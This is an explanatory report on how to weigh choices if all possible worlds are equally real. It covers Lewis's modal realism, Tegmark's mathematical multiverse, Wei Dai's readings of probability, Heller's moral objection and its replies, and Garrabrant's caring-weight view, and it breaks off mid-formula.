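# Preferences without existence: how to choose if all possible worlds are equally real

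## The hypothesis, and what probability could mean if it is true

Preferences without existence is an idea in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will bring. Its premise is that every possible universe exists and none is more real than the others. People normally weigh the outcomes of a choice by how likely each one is, but if every outcome happens in some universe, it is unclear what "likely" means. In a post on the forum LessWrong, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, Wei Dai (2009) suggested that the weights could stand for how much the agent cares about each universe. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant worked out a version of this suggestion in a 2014 dialogue.

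### Possible worlds

A possible world is a complete way things could be, which in this report means a whole universe with its history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Worlds* introduces the notion with a woman at her desk. Her room is part of a house, the house is part of a city, and so on through the planet and the solar system, up to the situation that includes everything, which is the actual world. Things might have gone differently: species that survived might have died out, and children who were never conceived might have been born. Each such alternative, specified in every detail, is another possible world.

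Philosophers began to rely on possible worlds in the 1960s, because possible worlds give a plain meaning to "necessarily" and "possibly". A statement is necessarily true if it is true in every possible world, and possibly true if it is true in at least one. For example, there could have been blue swans if some possible world contains a blue swan. Most people who talk this way do not believe in a second universe with blue swans. Many take possible worlds to be abstract things, such as complete and consistent sets of sentences, only one of which describes anything concrete.

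The philosopher David Lewis defended modal realism, the view that all possible worlds exist in the same way as ours, causally cut off from one another. According to *David Lewis* (Bricker 2014), he took a world to be a thing whose parts are all related to one another in space and time, but not to anything outside it. Nobody can travel to another world, since any place a traveller could reach would be part of this one. Nobody lives in two worlds either. When Lewis said that a person could have been a plumber, he meant that the person has a "counterpart" in another world, someone else who closely resembles them and is a plumber.

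Lewis's reason for believing this, in *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), was that the hypothesis is "serviceable". It let him explain possibility and necessity using only "some" and "every", and give similar explanations of belief, causation and properties. He thought that a theory which needs fewer unexplained notions is more likely to be true. Bricker points out that Lewis noted this assumption but never questioned it. The hypothesis also requires an enormous number of things to exist. Oberlin College's teaching handout *Modal Realism* gives Lewis's reply that he was adding more things of a familiar kind and no new kind of thing. Someone who looks in the fridge at a party and says there is no beer is talking about the fridge, not denying that shops sell beer. In the same way, Lewis thought, people who deny that there are talking donkeys are talking only about this world, and are right.

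Lewis's account of the word "actual" matters a good deal for decisions. He treated it as a word like "here". A speaker in any world who calls that world actual is correct, just as speakers in Lima and Oslo are both correct to call their own city "here". To argue for this, he supposed the opposite, that actuality is a special property of only one world. A person in another world could then have exactly the same memories and evidence as a person in the special one, and be just as confident of being actual, so nobody could know that they were not the one who was mistaken. Lewis found such doubt absurd and rejected the special property. It follows from his view that the question "which world is the actual one?" has only the trivial answer "this one", which is correct in every world.

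### The mathematical multiverse

Max Tegmark reached a similar view from physics. *The Mathematical Universe* (Tegmark, 2007) starts by assuming that there is an external reality completely independent of human beings. A complete description of it should then make sense to any intelligence, so it cannot use words like "particle", whose meaning depends on human experience. Removing such words leaves only bare entities and the relations between them, which mathematicians call a structure. Tegmark's smallest example has two elements, and its structure is the same whether one calls them 0 and 1 and combines them by addition, with 1 + 1 = 0, or calls them "even" and "odd".

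Tegmark then argues that if a mathematical structure captures everything about the universe, there is no difference between the two. The universe is mathematics, not merely something that mathematics describes well. This raises the physicist John Wheeler's question of why our universe has these equations and not others. Tegmark answers that there is nothing to explain, because every mathematical structure is as physically real as ours. He calls the whole collection the Level IV multiverse (the lower levels are distant regions of space, regions with different physical constants, and the branches of quantum mechanics). It excludes the many imaginable things that have no consistent mathematical definition. Tegmark also considers a narrower version in which the only structures that exist are those a computer could define.

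The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *This review of Max Tegmark's book also occurs infinitely often*, agrees that the physical world matches some mathematical structure, and thinks a first-year science student could accept that much. He thinks the rest of the hypothesis has almost no content. If the laws of nature are elegant, Tegmark can take this as a sign that the universe is mathematical, and if they are messy, he can say that ours are a more or less random pick from the laws that permit life. This seems a fair complaint against the multiverse as physics, though a hypothesis that makes no useful predictions can still be true.

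Tegmark describes his multiverse as Lewis's modal realism in mathematical terms, but the two do not contain quite the same worlds. Lewis's worlds contain concrete things that have properties of their own and are related in space and time, whereas many of Tegmark's structures have nothing resembling time. They also differ over what counts as one world. If two worlds had exactly the same pattern of relations, but two fundamental properties unknown to our physics had swapped places, Lewis would count two worlds, while Tegmark would count one because he considers structures with the same pattern identical. We have to decide how to count such cases before we can give each world a weight.

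Neither version assigns weights to worlds. A measure is an assignment of weights to worlds or to observers, and an objective measure would fix how real each of them is. Physicists have wanted one so that they can make predictions. Tegmark's *Shut up and calculate* (2007) proposes a test of the multiverse on the grounds that, if there are many universes, people should expect to find themselves in a typical one. But "typical" has no meaning unless each universe has a weight. Aaronson observes that no one has any idea how to measure what fraction of the mathematical multiverse consists of worlds that contain a single cube and nothing else. The usual hope is that a correct measure exists and has yet to be discovered. The measureless multiverse is the hypothesis that all possible worlds exist and no objective measure ranks or weights them.

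### What probabilities do in a choice

To see what is missing without a measure, it helps to look at an ordinary bet. Someone offers a coin toss that pays 6 dollars on heads and costs 4 dollars on tails. Assume that each dollar is worth the same to the person who must decide. The standard advice is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum, over possible outcomes, of probability times value. For a fair coin this gives

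0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × (−4) = 1.

Refusing gives 0, so it is better to accept. If the coin lands heads only three times in ten, the sum is 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × (−4) = −1, and it is better to refuse. The two choices are equally good when the probability of heads is 0.4.

The payoffs are the same in both cases and only the probabilities have changed. The probabilities set a rate of exchange between outcomes on heads and outcomes on tails. At even odds, a dollar gained on heads makes up for a dollar lost on tails, but if the probability of heads is three in ten, it takes $2.33. Any set of numbers that fixes these rates will yield a decision, whatever the numbers stand for. Decision theorists often take them to be degrees of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes that nothing in the formalism requires this and that they could be read as objective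 chances instead.

Now suppose that all possible worlds are real. This coin lands heads in one world and tails in another that was identical up to the toss, so both payoffs occur. An agent can still calculate the expected payoff, but it needs to explain where the probability of 0.5 comes from and what it is half of.

### Why equal weights fail

Giving every world the same weight is natural if no world is more real than any other, but it works only if there are finitely many worlds.

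If worlds can be listed as world 1, world 2, world 3 and so on without end, they cannot all have equal probability. (Mathematicians call such a collection countable. Tegmark's computable structures are countable because a finite string of bits specifies each one.) The weights should add up to 1, as probabilities do. If each world has a weight of one millionth, the first million worlds already add up to 1, and infinitely many remain. Any smaller positive weight also gives a total that grows past every limit, while a weight of zero gives a total of zero. This argument assumes that the weight of an infinite collection is the sum of the weights of its members, which is the usual rule in probability theory.

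Perhaps the weights need not add up to 1. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number never changes which act comes out best, so an agent might give each world a weight of 1 and add up the results. But this fails for the coin bet if there are infinitely many heads worlds and infinitely many tails worlds. If the agent adds them up in pairs, one of each, every pair contributes 6 − 4 = 2 and the total rises without limit. If it takes one heads world and then two tails worlds each time, every group contributes 6 − 4 − 4 = −2 and the total falls without limit. Both procedures eventually reach every world. The order in which the agent adds up the worlds therefore determines whether the bet comes out very good or very bad, and nothing about the worlds favours one order.

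Lewis's plurality is larger still, with continuum many worlds according to the Oberlin College handout, as many as there are points on a line. One can spread weight evenly along a line by giving each stretch weight in proportion to its length, but what counts as "evenly" depends on how one has labelled the points. Imagine worlds that differ only in some constant of nature, which can take any value from 0 to 1. One physicist labels each world by the constant and spreads the weight evenly, so the worlds where the constant is below 0.5 get half of it. A second physicist prefers equations that use the square of the constant, so she labels each world by the square and spreads the weight evenly over those labels. The same worlds now have labels below 0.25 and get a quarter of the weight, even though each physicist treated all worlds alike under their own labelling. A commenter on Dai's post made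 the same point by stretching the interval from 0 to 1 over the entire number line, which turns an even distribution into an uneven one.

Another commenter defended equal weights. Two tosses of a fair coin have four possible results, and each gets a quarter. Even a coin that lands heads two times in three could be compatible with equal weights, if two thirds of the possible fine details of hand and air lead to heads and each possibility counts the same. The commenter also argued that if physics allows only finitely many arrangements of matter, the problem of infinity doesn't arise. Dai answered that the weights must be fixed before the agent takes account of anything it has observed, and that even now nobody can be sure the world is finite. That seems right. A finite limit on arrangements would in any case apply to only one kind of universe, and the hypothesis covers all kinds.

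### Weighting worlds by simplicity

So the weights have to be unequal, and the best-known proposal makes them depend on simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it in a chosen programming language. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a million times. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to produce it is usually to write it out. A collection can be much simpler than its members. Tegmark's example is the whole numbers. A very short program can list them all, but a program that prints one particular large number usually has to contain that number.

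The universal prior bases weights on complexity by giving each program of n bits a weight of 1/2ⁿ. An output's weight is the total for all the programs that produce it. A ten-bit program therefore contributes 1/1,024, which is the chance of producing that program by tossing a coin for each bit. A thirty-bit program contributes about one billionth. The programs must be "self-delimiting", which means that no program is also the beginning of a longer one, and this keeps the total weight from exceeding 1. The mathematician Ray Solomonoff used such a weighting in the 1960s as a starting point for prediction, in the method now known as Solomonoff induction.

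These weights can have a finite sum even over infinitely many worlds, so an agent can again evaluate bets across worlds. Suppose that a ten-bit program generates one world and a thirty-bit program generates another, ignoring any longer programs for either. The simpler world then weighs 2²⁰ (1,048,576) times as much. An agent using the universal prior would give up a million dollars in the complex world to gain two dollars in the simple one. No computer can calculate the universal prior exactly, as Aaronson mentions, but it is well defined once someone has picked a programming language. Tegmark suggests weights of this form in case his multiverse turns out to need a measure.

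None of this explains what the weights measure. Solomonoff used them as expectations about what data will come next. But if all the worlds exist, the ten-bit world and the thirty-bit world both exist, and it is unclear what it means for the ten-bit world to have a million times the weight.

### Dai's four readings of probability

Dai treats probabilities as weights on possible worlds and asks what the weights could mean if all the worlds are equally real. Dai's post goes through four answers, each of which Dai had held at some point.

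The mainstream view is that only one possible world is real and that probabilities are beliefs about which one it is. Giving heads a probability of one half means being evenly split between believing that the coin lands heads in the real world and believing that it lands tails. Dai finds three difficulties with this view. It seems arbitrary that one world should be real and the rest not. Most possible worlds are lifeless, so it would take great luck for the real one to contain anybody. And no one knows anything about the process that picked the real world, if there was one, so there is no basis for assigning prior probabilities to the worlds. Tegmark uses the point about luck in *Parallel Universes*, arguing that most mathematical structures are probably lifeless but that, if all of them exist, observers are certain to find themselves in one that supports life.

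Alternatively, all possible worlds are real, and probabilities are beliefs about which of them I am in. Then there is no mystery about why one world was chosen, and my uncertainty is like that of someone who wakes on a train and wonders which station it has reached. But before I have observed anything, I have no reason to think I am in one world rather than another. This suggests giving every world equal weight, which is impossible.

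Alternatively, some worlds could be more real than others, and a probability could measure how real a world is. Forum writers call this quantity "reality fluid". Even odds on the coin would then mean that the heads worlds and the tails worlds have the same amount of it. Dai thinks this view has similar problems to the view that only one world is real. It seems arbitrary which worlds get more fluid, and an agent that has observed nothing has no information about how the fluid is distributed.

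On the remaining reading, all possible worlds are real and probabilities represent how much an agent cares about what happens in each of them. These caring weights are used in place of ordinary probabilities and are separate from the values of the outcomes. In the coin bet, winning is worth 6 in a heads world and losing is worth −4 in a tails world, and the caring weights determine how much each world counts in the total. A commenter suggested that giving heads a probability of one half means caring equally about the selves who see heads and the selves who see tails. Dai grants that these weights look arbitrary too, but people's values may be arbitrary in a way that their beliefs may not, so perhaps this matters less. Dai also gives a gloomier version of the same thought, in which the caring reading moves one more hard problem into the set of unsolved problems about values.

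Dai objects that all four are arbitrary. The starting weights are meant to express total ignorance, yet any definite set of weights contains information. Even the universal prior contains information about which computer the programs run on, and someone who had observed nothing would have no way to get it. One might reply that people never start from total ignorance, because evolution has built useful expectations into their genes. Dai answers that those expectations are worth trusting only if evolution itself worked somewhat like a learner revising its expectations in the light of evidence, and such a learner would also have needed starting weights.

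So Dai claims only to "lean" towards the caring interpretation, because arbitrary weights are easiest to accept if they express how much we care about each world. This interpretation also suits updateless decision theory, which Dai had proposed earlier. In that theory, an agent uses its initial weights to choose the best overall plan and does not discard worlds that its observations seem to rule out. The argument from arbitrariness gives a reason to prefer caring weights to the alternatives if some weights have to be arbitrary. Someone who thinks there is a correct but undiscovered starting point for belief will not find this argument very persuasive.

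One reader asked whether any of this could change what a person does. Dai thought it could, because each reading suggests a different way to look for the right weights. If the weights are beliefs, we would look for what makes a belief reasonable before there is evidence, and if they are degrees of caring, we would turn to moral philosophy, which already studies what is worth wanting. The person with the coin still has to say yes or no. If every possible world is real, the coin lands heads in one world and tails in another whatever the person answers, and somewhere someone exactly like them up to the moment of decision gives the opposite answer. This leaves the question of how anyone should choose in such a case.

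## If every possible world is real, does any choice matter?

The coin bet concerned only money, but the same difficulty arises for moral choices. Robert Adams (1974), in *Theories of Actuality*, asked what is wrong with bringing about an evil if it will happen in some other world anyway. He directed the question at Lewis's view that "actual" works like "here", which makes our world special only to those who live in it. Adams thought that, although the sorrows of a character in a novel may move us, we do not really think it bad that evils occur in merely possible worlds, whereas we think it very bad to make them actual. If the other worlds are as real as ours, it is hard to see why making an evil actual should matter so much. Adams doubted that Lewis could give an ethically satisfying answer.

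Adams gave the point only a paragraph. Mark Heller developed it into a full argument in his 2003 paper *The Immorality of Modal Realism*.

### The drowning children

Max Cresswell (2005), in *Even Modal Realists Should Do the Best They Can*, quotes Heller's cases at length. In the simplest one, a child called Righty is drowning. Roz can easily row out and rescue her, nobody else can, and Roz knows all this. Roz obviously has to rescue her, and Heller thinks any metaphysical theory that implies otherwise is wrong.

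He then adds a second child, Lefty, who is drowning on a distant planet where only a colonist called Lisa can help. Roz and Lisa are in exactly the same mental state before they decide. If Roz chooses to save Righty, the first physical sign of her choice will be that an electron in her brain goes into "spin up". If she chooses to walk on, the electron will go into "spin down". The same is true of Lisa, but a law of nature ensures that the two electrons always end up in opposite states. So exactly one of the women will save the child in front of her, which means that Lefty will drown if Roz saves Righty and live if she doesn't. Heller thinks it is no longer clear that Roz must save Righty.

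According to Heller, modal realism puts everyone in this position all the time. The argument has these steps:

1. Every way a world could be is a way some world is. So in some world a person just like Roz saves a child just like Righty, and in another a person just like Roz lets the child drown.
2. The collection of all worlds could not have been different. It contains the same rescues and the same drownings whatever Roz does.
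3. The people in other worlds are as real as we are, and their lives matter as much as ours.
4. The reason to prevent an evil is that there will then be less evil in total.
5. Therefore Roz has no reason to save Righty.

Heller then concludes that modal realism is false, because Roz plainly has a reason to save Righty. Kristie Miller (2006), in *Morality in a branching universe*, notes that philosophers disagree about whether anyone may argue from a moral claim to a claim about what exists. The blog post *Deriving an 'is' from an 'ought'* (Vacchablogga, 2024) argues more specifically that if Roz's duty depends on the consequences of her act across the whole of reality, as step 4 implies, she cannot be sure of her duty until she knows whether other worlds exist, so Heller cannot use her duty to show that they don't. If her duty doesn't depend on those consequences, step 4 is false.

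This criticism applies only to Heller's last step. Someone who already believes that all possible worlds are real will stop at step 5, and has to either accept that step or find a mistake in an earlier one.

### Infinite sums are a separate problem

Heller's argument is similar to, but distinct from, a worry that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised about infinite universes. Suppose there is only one universe, but it is infinite and contains infinitely many good lives and infinitely many bad ones. Saving a child adds a finite amount of good to an infinite amount, so the total stays the same size. If acts matter only by changing the total, then nothing a human can do matters.

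In Bostrom's case, the rescue saves a child who would otherwise have died, and nobody anywhere is worse off. The difficulty comes from the arithmetic of infinite totals, and a natural fix is to compare the two outcomes person by person, which favours the rescue. This fix doesn't help with Roz's case, which involves two children and no infinities, because Righty's survival goes together with Lefty's death.

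Both worries apply to Lewis's plurality, and the second does not cancel the first, because step 2 is about the collection itself, which contains the same events in whatever order anyone counts them. Infinitely many worlds of equal weight may have no definite total, as with the coin bet, and if so, there is no total to stay fixed. Step 4 could then refer to "the whole of what happens" instead of "total evil", and Roz would still make no difference to it.

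### Lewis's reply

Lewis answered Adams in *On the Plurality of Worlds*. He accepted step 2 and agreed that it is futile to want the whole system of worlds to be a certain way, but he denied that people usually want this. In *Robert Adam's Indifference Objection to Lewis' Modal Realism*, the forum writer sordavie (2004) quotes Lewis's comparison with wanting to live. Someone who wants to live wants to be alive themselves, not merely for a life of that kind to go on in some world or other. Cresswell gives the example of a lottery player who knows that somebody will win and wants to be the one.

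Lewis thought that moral aims are similar. A person who brings about evils is, in his phrase, "a causal source of evil" (quoted in Vossen 2007, *Value Judgments and Possible Worlds*), and nothing that happens elsewhere changes that. So Lewis rejected step 4. He thought it would trouble only an especially pure kind of utilitarian, who wants to maximise the total good regardless of where it is and who enjoys it. In his view, evils in other worlds should not seem relevant even for a moment to people who think of morality in terms of virtue and loyalty, or of rules and duties (quoted in Nolan 2021, *What Would Lewis Do?*). Lewis called ordinary moral aims "egocentric", but Nolan points out that he used the word broadly, to cover concern for one's family and even for everyone on one's planet.

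The philosopher J. J. C. Smart (1984) had argued that if all possible worlds are real, the only ethics left is an ethics of one's own world, which he compared to caring only about one's own tribe or nation. Lewis was content with that. He thought an ethics of our own world was already too universal, and called it "a betrayal of our particular affections".

A better defence against Smart's comparison is that a tribe that ignores its starving neighbours could have sent them food, but nobody can send anything to another world. Miller suggests that we have duties only to real people with whom we have some causal connection. On this view, we have no duties to the people in Lewis's other worlds because we cannot affect them, and we can accept this without thinking that they matter less.

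Alexander Pruss believes that Lewis's modal realism destroys the half of ethics in which consequences matter. On his view, if total reality is always the same, no suffering is ever relieved, and at most we have duties about our own conduct, such as not lying. This seems too pessimistic. A person who gives money for famine relief wants fewer people to starve, and fewer people in her world will. She can care about consequences as much as any utilitarian does, as long as she counts them within her own world.

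Nolan is mainly interested in a tension in Lewis's thinking. Lewis held that a rational agent maximises expected value, yet he also wrote that consequentialism, which judges acts by the value of their outcomes, is "all wrong as everyday ethics". One way to ease the tension is to let different agents promote different values. Nolan suspects that Lewis may have meant to reject only the version of consequentialism in which everyone must promote the same good. An agent who values what happens in her own world can then maximise expected value in the ordinary way and still deny step 4.

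Still, I doubt that only the pure utilitarian has anything to worry about, and Lewis himself gave a reason for doubt some years earlier.

Lewis wrote in *Reply to McMichael* (1978) that few people have reached a stable balance between their utilitarian inclinations and their inclination to count sins. Smart adds that many believers in strict duties also recognise a duty of benevolence, so they too must care about consequences to some extent. If such people act partly because they want there to be less suffering, wherever it is, then modal realism takes away that part of their reason to act.

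The forum post by sordavie raises a different objection. On Lewis's account of causation, saying that an act caused a death means that the death does not occur in the most similar worlds without the act. So sordavie argues that anyone who wants to avoid causing evil must take an interest in other worlds, and that Lewis therefore contradicted himself. This does not follow, because a person can use facts about other worlds to work out what she causes in this one without caring what happens in them. A driver can likewise use a map of other roads to find out where her own road leads without caring what happens on the others.

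### What it means that someone else does it

Lewis's reply depends on his claim that nobody lives in more than one world. Vossen shows why with a traveller who could use a nearby rope to save his friend from quicksand. If the traveller exists in many worlds, he saves her in some and lets her sink in others, so he is an evildoer whatever he does here. But if he lives only in this world and saves her, he has done nothing wrong, because the travellers who let their friends sink in other worlds are only his counterparts.

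But the same claim seems to provide an excuse. Suppose the traveller lets his friend sink while their guide, tied to a tree, watches. When the guide protests, the traveller answers that strictly speaking he could not have saved her. Somebody very like him saved somebody very like her, but in another world. The guide might say that having such a counterpart is enough to make the traveller responsible. In that case the guide is responsible too, since he also has a counterpart who saves the friend. Adams, who had a related concern, thought that our beliefs about responsibility assume that the very same person could have acted otherwise.

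Cresswell's defence of Lewis answers both this excuse and Heller's argument. Modal realism is partly a theory of what "could" means. In that theory, "Roz's counterpart saves the child in another world" means only "Roz could have saved the child". Heller's premise that if Roz does not save the child, a counterpart will, then means that if Roz does not save the child, she could have, which is a reason to blame her. If no counterpart of hers saved anyone, she could not have saved the child either, and nobody could reproach her for failing.

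Cresswell also sets out the philosopher Fred Feldman's rule for what a person ought to do. A person should do something if, among the worlds open to them at that moment, one in which they do it is better than all those in which they don't. Righty survives in some of the worlds open to Roz, and if one of these is better than all those in which the child drowns, Roz must save her. The rule can also distinguish the traveller from the guide, because the traveller's hands are free and he pulls the rope in some of the worlds open to him, while the guide pulls it in none of his. The rule requires a ranking of worlds, but it works equally well whether the worlds are concrete places or sets of sentences.

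Cresswell also argues that Heller's reasoning would create a problem for people who believe in only one concrete world. They too want to say things like "if it were raining, she ought to offer him a lift". On their view the rainy world is abstract, and whatever she fails to do there happens in some other abstract world with the same standing. By Heller's reasoning, she therefore has no obligation in the rainy world, and the sentence is false.

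This is a good defence of Lewis, but it doesn't cover every view on which other worlds are real. Cresswell agrees with almost everything Heller says about disconnected regions of the actual world, where real people do the opposite of what we do. He only denies that Lewis's worlds are such regions, and he concedes that Lewis may have trouble distinguishing the two. Tegmark says that his mathematical structures are physically real, and does not offer them as an account of the word "could". On that view the other child really drowns, so Cresswell's defence offers little comfort to someone who believes in other worlds for Tegmark's reasons.

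In a 2017 reply to Heller, the philosopher Bob Fischer argued that modal realists can judge the same act by two standards. In ordinary life we ignore people in other worlds, just as someone who says there is no beer ignores the beer in the shops. By that standard it is plainly wrong to let the child drown, but it is permissible if we take everyone in every world into account. Fischer compared this with the view that I know I have hands in ordinary conversation, where I may ignore the possibility that a demon is deceiving me, but not once someone has raised that possibility.

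Fischer applied the same distinction to regret. If a woman's rescue of one child is accompanied by another child's death in another world, it would be absurd by the ordinary standard for her to regret the rescue. It wouldn't be absurd if she took all worlds into account, but Fischer thought that people rarely if ever have reason to do so. This reply is weakest for anyone trying to decide how to live in a multiverse, because they are already thinking about the other worlds and need a reason to stop.

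### Newcomb's problem

The replies to Heller discussed so far restrict whose good or which acts count. Scott Hill (2022), in *Modal Realism is a Newcomb Problem*, instead argues that a fixed total doesn't imply that Roz's act makes no difference.

In Newcomb's problem, a person faces two boxes. One contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take both boxes or only the closed one. A perfectly reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the closed box only if it predicted that the person would take just that box.

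Two ways of reasoning about this are well known. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. Taking only the closed box is a sure sign that it contains the million, and taking both is a sure sign that it is empty, so the comparison is between $1,000,000 and $1,000. *Causal decision theory* recommends the act that would bring about the best results. The predictor has already either filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing the person does now can change that. If p is the probability that the million is there, taking only the closed box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so taking both is better by $1,000 whatever p is. Decision theorists say that taking both "dominates" taking one. Lewis favoured taking both boxes, as do most philosophers who have written on the problem.

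Hill argues that Roz is in the same position. Her counterpart is like a predictor's model of her, except that it does the opposite of what she does. Her act is evidence about what the counterpart does, but it has no effect on it, since nothing in one world can cause anything in another. Hill sets out the possible results for the two children as follows:

| | Counterpart saves a child | Counterpart lets a child die |
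|---|---|---|
| **You save a child** | Two saved | One saved, one dead |
| **You let a child die** | One saved, one dead | Two dead |

In either column, the top row has one more survivor than the bottom row. Let p be the probability that the counterpart saves a child. The expected number of survivors is 1 + p for someone who saves a child and p for someone who doesn't. Saving the child adds one expected survivor whatever p is, so a causal decision theorist should do it, even if she counts children in all worlds equally.

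The evidential calculation gives a different result. You know that your counterpart will do the opposite of what you do, so the cells "two saved" and "two dead" never occur. Whether you save the child or let the child die, you learn that your counterpart does the other, so the expected number of survivors is 1 either way. The evidential decision theorist is therefore indifferent, as Heller said. This differs slightly from the original problem, where evidential reasoning strongly favors taking one box.

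Heller had anticipated part of this. He argued that what matters is whether the other child's death is inevitable given Roz's choice, and that it doesn't matter whether the inevitability is causal. Hill compares this with an argument by the philosopher John Leslie for taking one box. Leslie imagined a perfectly symmetrical, deterministic universe in which everyone has a double. If he wanted a bird killed in the other half, he would only have to throw a stone at one in his own half, and he thought this was as good as causing the second death. People who take both boxes reject that reasoning, and Hill says they should reject Heller's as well.

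A further objection is that people who save children always have counterparts who don't, so the savers never do better overall. People who take one box in Newcomb's problem object in the same way that they are the ones with the millions. Lewis answered that the people who took both boxes never had a chance at a million, because the closed box was already empty when they chose. Hill answers similarly that, under modal realism, a person who saves a child never had a chance to make the counterpart save one too.

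### Why Hill needs impossible worlds

Hill's argument depends on the claim that if you were to save the child, no child in any world would die who would otherwise have lived. The corresponding claim in Newcomb's problem is that taking both boxes would not empty the closed one. This is easy to defend, because money does not vanish from a box without a violation of the laws of nature.

On Lewis's general test for such statements, "If A were true, C would be true" holds if some world in which both A and C are true is more similar to ours than any world in which A is true and C is false. Hill's claim is about all the worlds together, and no possible world contains all the worlds. So there is no possible world in which you save the child and everyone in the rest of the plurality acts as before, and Hill's claim is false by Lewis's test.

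To get round this, Hill adds impossible worlds, an idea he takes from Barak Krakauer. These are sets of propositions that describe ways things could not be, rather than further places of the kind Lewis believed in. Some of them describe a plurality that differs from the real one. To judge how similar an impossible world is to ours, Hill adopts Krakauer's ordering, on which it is most important to avoid breaking the laws of logic, then the laws of metaphysics, and only then to avoid large violations of physical law.

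Suppose that you save the child and, as a result, a counterpart who would have saved another child lets it die. If your act caused this, it had an effect in another world, which is a contradiction because worlds by definition have no causal contact. If nothing caused it, there must be a necessary connection between two separate people. Lewis denied that such connections exist, so this would break a law of metaphysics. An impossible world in which the counterpart does what they would have done anyway avoids both problems. Hill concludes that this world is more similar to ours, and so his claim is true.

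This argument seems to have a gap. Suppose you and your counterpart are the only two people in your situation, and you in fact let the child die while your counterpart saves one. If you had saved the child and your counterpart had not changed, nobody anywhere would have let a child die in that situation, so a possibility would be missing from the plurality. But the principle that no possibility is missing is central to modal realism, and it has as good a claim to be a law of metaphysics as Lewis's ban on necessary connections. Hill's ordering does not obviously settle which of the two to give up. If the plurality contains many duplicates of every situation, one more rescue leaves no possibility missing, but then no particular counterpart has to do the opposite of what you do, and the table no longer describes the case.

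Hill grants that if nothing connects counterparts, it is mysterious that they always happen to act in opposite ways. He replies that a necessary connection would be just as mysterious, and that Lewis has good reason to prefer the mystery that fits the rest of his metaphysics.

### If causal decision theory is wrong

Hill is undecided about Newcomb's problem and offers the argument mainly on Lewis's behalf. His argument requires a predictor that cannot be wrong. A commenter on Pruss's post objects that, if people have free will and it is incompatible with determinism, such a predictor is possible only if something like backwards causation links the choice to the prediction, and in that case it is right to take one box. Hill replies in the same discussion that Lewis thought free will and determinism were compatible, so if the argument fails here, Lewis has one problem instead of two.

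An evidential decision theorist cannot use Hill's argument, but she can still have a reason to save the drowning child. On the evidential calculation, both acts lead to one survivor, so even a slight preference for the child in front of her breaks the tie. Suppose she gives a life in her own world a weight of 1 and a life in the counterpart's world a weight of w. Saving the child is then worth 1 to her and letting it die is worth w, so she should save it whenever w is less than 1. If she counts every life in every world equally, w is 1 and she has no reason to prefer either act, as Heller concluded.

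She could also question whether her counterpart must do the opposite. If she thinks of her choice as the output of a decision procedure that many similar agents share, then those agents act as she does, and her choice settles what happens in all of their worlds.

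## Caring about possible worlds in place of believing in an actual one

An agent whose choice settles what happens in many worlds at once must still decide how much each world counts. Dai suggested that this could depend on how much the agent cares about each one. Scott Garrabrant developed the suggestion in *Preferences without Existence* (2014), a short dialogue posted on LessWrong in the hope that readers would either share his view or explain what was wrong with it. He believes in a multiverse at least as large as Tegmark's, with no measure over its worlds.

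### The creatures in the Game of Life

The dialogue has two speakers, A and B, and B holds Garrabrant's own view. They discuss the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each live or dead. At every time step, a simple rule sets each cell's next state based on its current state and those of its neighbours, so the starting pattern determines the entire future. In a fictional example, A tells B that a solid square of live cells, 2,791 on each side, eventually gives rise to creatures with language and technology. After about 1.6 quadrillion steps, one of them has worked out how to build a device that would destroy their universe, and others are trying to stop him. A knows this from a computer simulation. B hopes the creatures will survive, and A then changes the story bit by bit.

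A reports that the project has become secret, so the simulation will continue but nobody will hear how it ends. B still hopes that the creatures live long and happy lives. This is an ordinary preference. People want their grandchildren to flourish after they themselves are dead, though they will never learn whether it happens.

Then A says that the researchers have cancelled the project and stopped the simulation, so the creatures won't survive. B answers that the hope was always that the rule and the starting square determine a good future for the creatures. The rule and the square determine every later step, whether or not a computer works it out.

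Most of the argument depends on this step. B's hope is less odd than it sounds, because what the rule produces later is a mathematical fact, and mathematicians often hope that a conjecture is true. But the hope is for the creatures' welfare, and anyone who thinks that creatures have no welfare unless something physical runs them will not share it. B's view also implies that stopping the simulation did the creatures no harm, since their history continues in the mathematics as before.

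A then claims to have mixed up the rules, and says the creatures live under a different one, similar to the Game of Life but so complicated that it takes millions of bits to write down. B still hopes they survive, but much less strongly. B finds it more beautiful and more important when an interesting world comes out of simple beginnings, and calls this a personal preference (several readers thought it unfair to those who live in complicated worlds). Finally, A says that nobody ever ran any of the simulations or ever will, and asks whether B would still prefer life to be in the simple world rather than the complicated one. B would, and adds that this has nothing to do with simple worlds being more likely to exist. Even if our universe were all there was, B would want simple mathematical laws to give rise to happy creatures.

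A shares this wish but thinks it negligible compared with wishes about things that really exist. B replies that "really exist", in A's sense, doesn't refer to anything. The dialogue makes a good case that a person can have preferences about a world without first deciding whether it exists. But this doesn't refute A, who can accept it and still care far more about whatever does exist.

### What "exists" still means

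Under B's claim, the word "exists" is still useful, because Garrabrant rejects only the sense that is not relative to any observer. A commenter pointed out that "Paris exists but Minas Tirith doesn't" gives real information to someone who knows little about French history or Tolkien's novels. Garrabrant replied that the sentence means that Paris is somewhere in the visible universe and Minas Tirith is not.

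Garrabrant goes further than Lewis, who treated "actual" as a word like "here" but used "exists" for the things in every world. Garrabrant treats "exists" as a word like "here" too. On this view, if some world contains Minas Tirith but not Paris, its inhabitants are right to say that Minas Tirith exists and Paris doesn't, and there is no further question about which city really exists.

Limiting what exists to the visible universe seems too narrow, because astronomers say that galaxies exist whose light will never reach us. The commenter preferred to say that something exists if our best explanation of experience implies it, which would include those galaxies. Such choices of meaning matter a good deal. For example, one reader of *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* observed that Dai's four readings of probability are the same view if "real" means "in the world I'm in" in the first, "possible"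 in the second, "likely" in the third and "important to me" in the fourth.

### The rule for choosing

If existence supplies no weights, the agent's preferences have to supply them. Garrabrant told a commenter that he maximises the sum of caring times value, with no probabilities involved. Written out, the agent should choose the policy π that makes

c(w₁) × V(w₁, π) + c(w₂) × V(w₂, π) + c(w₃) × V(w₃, π) + …

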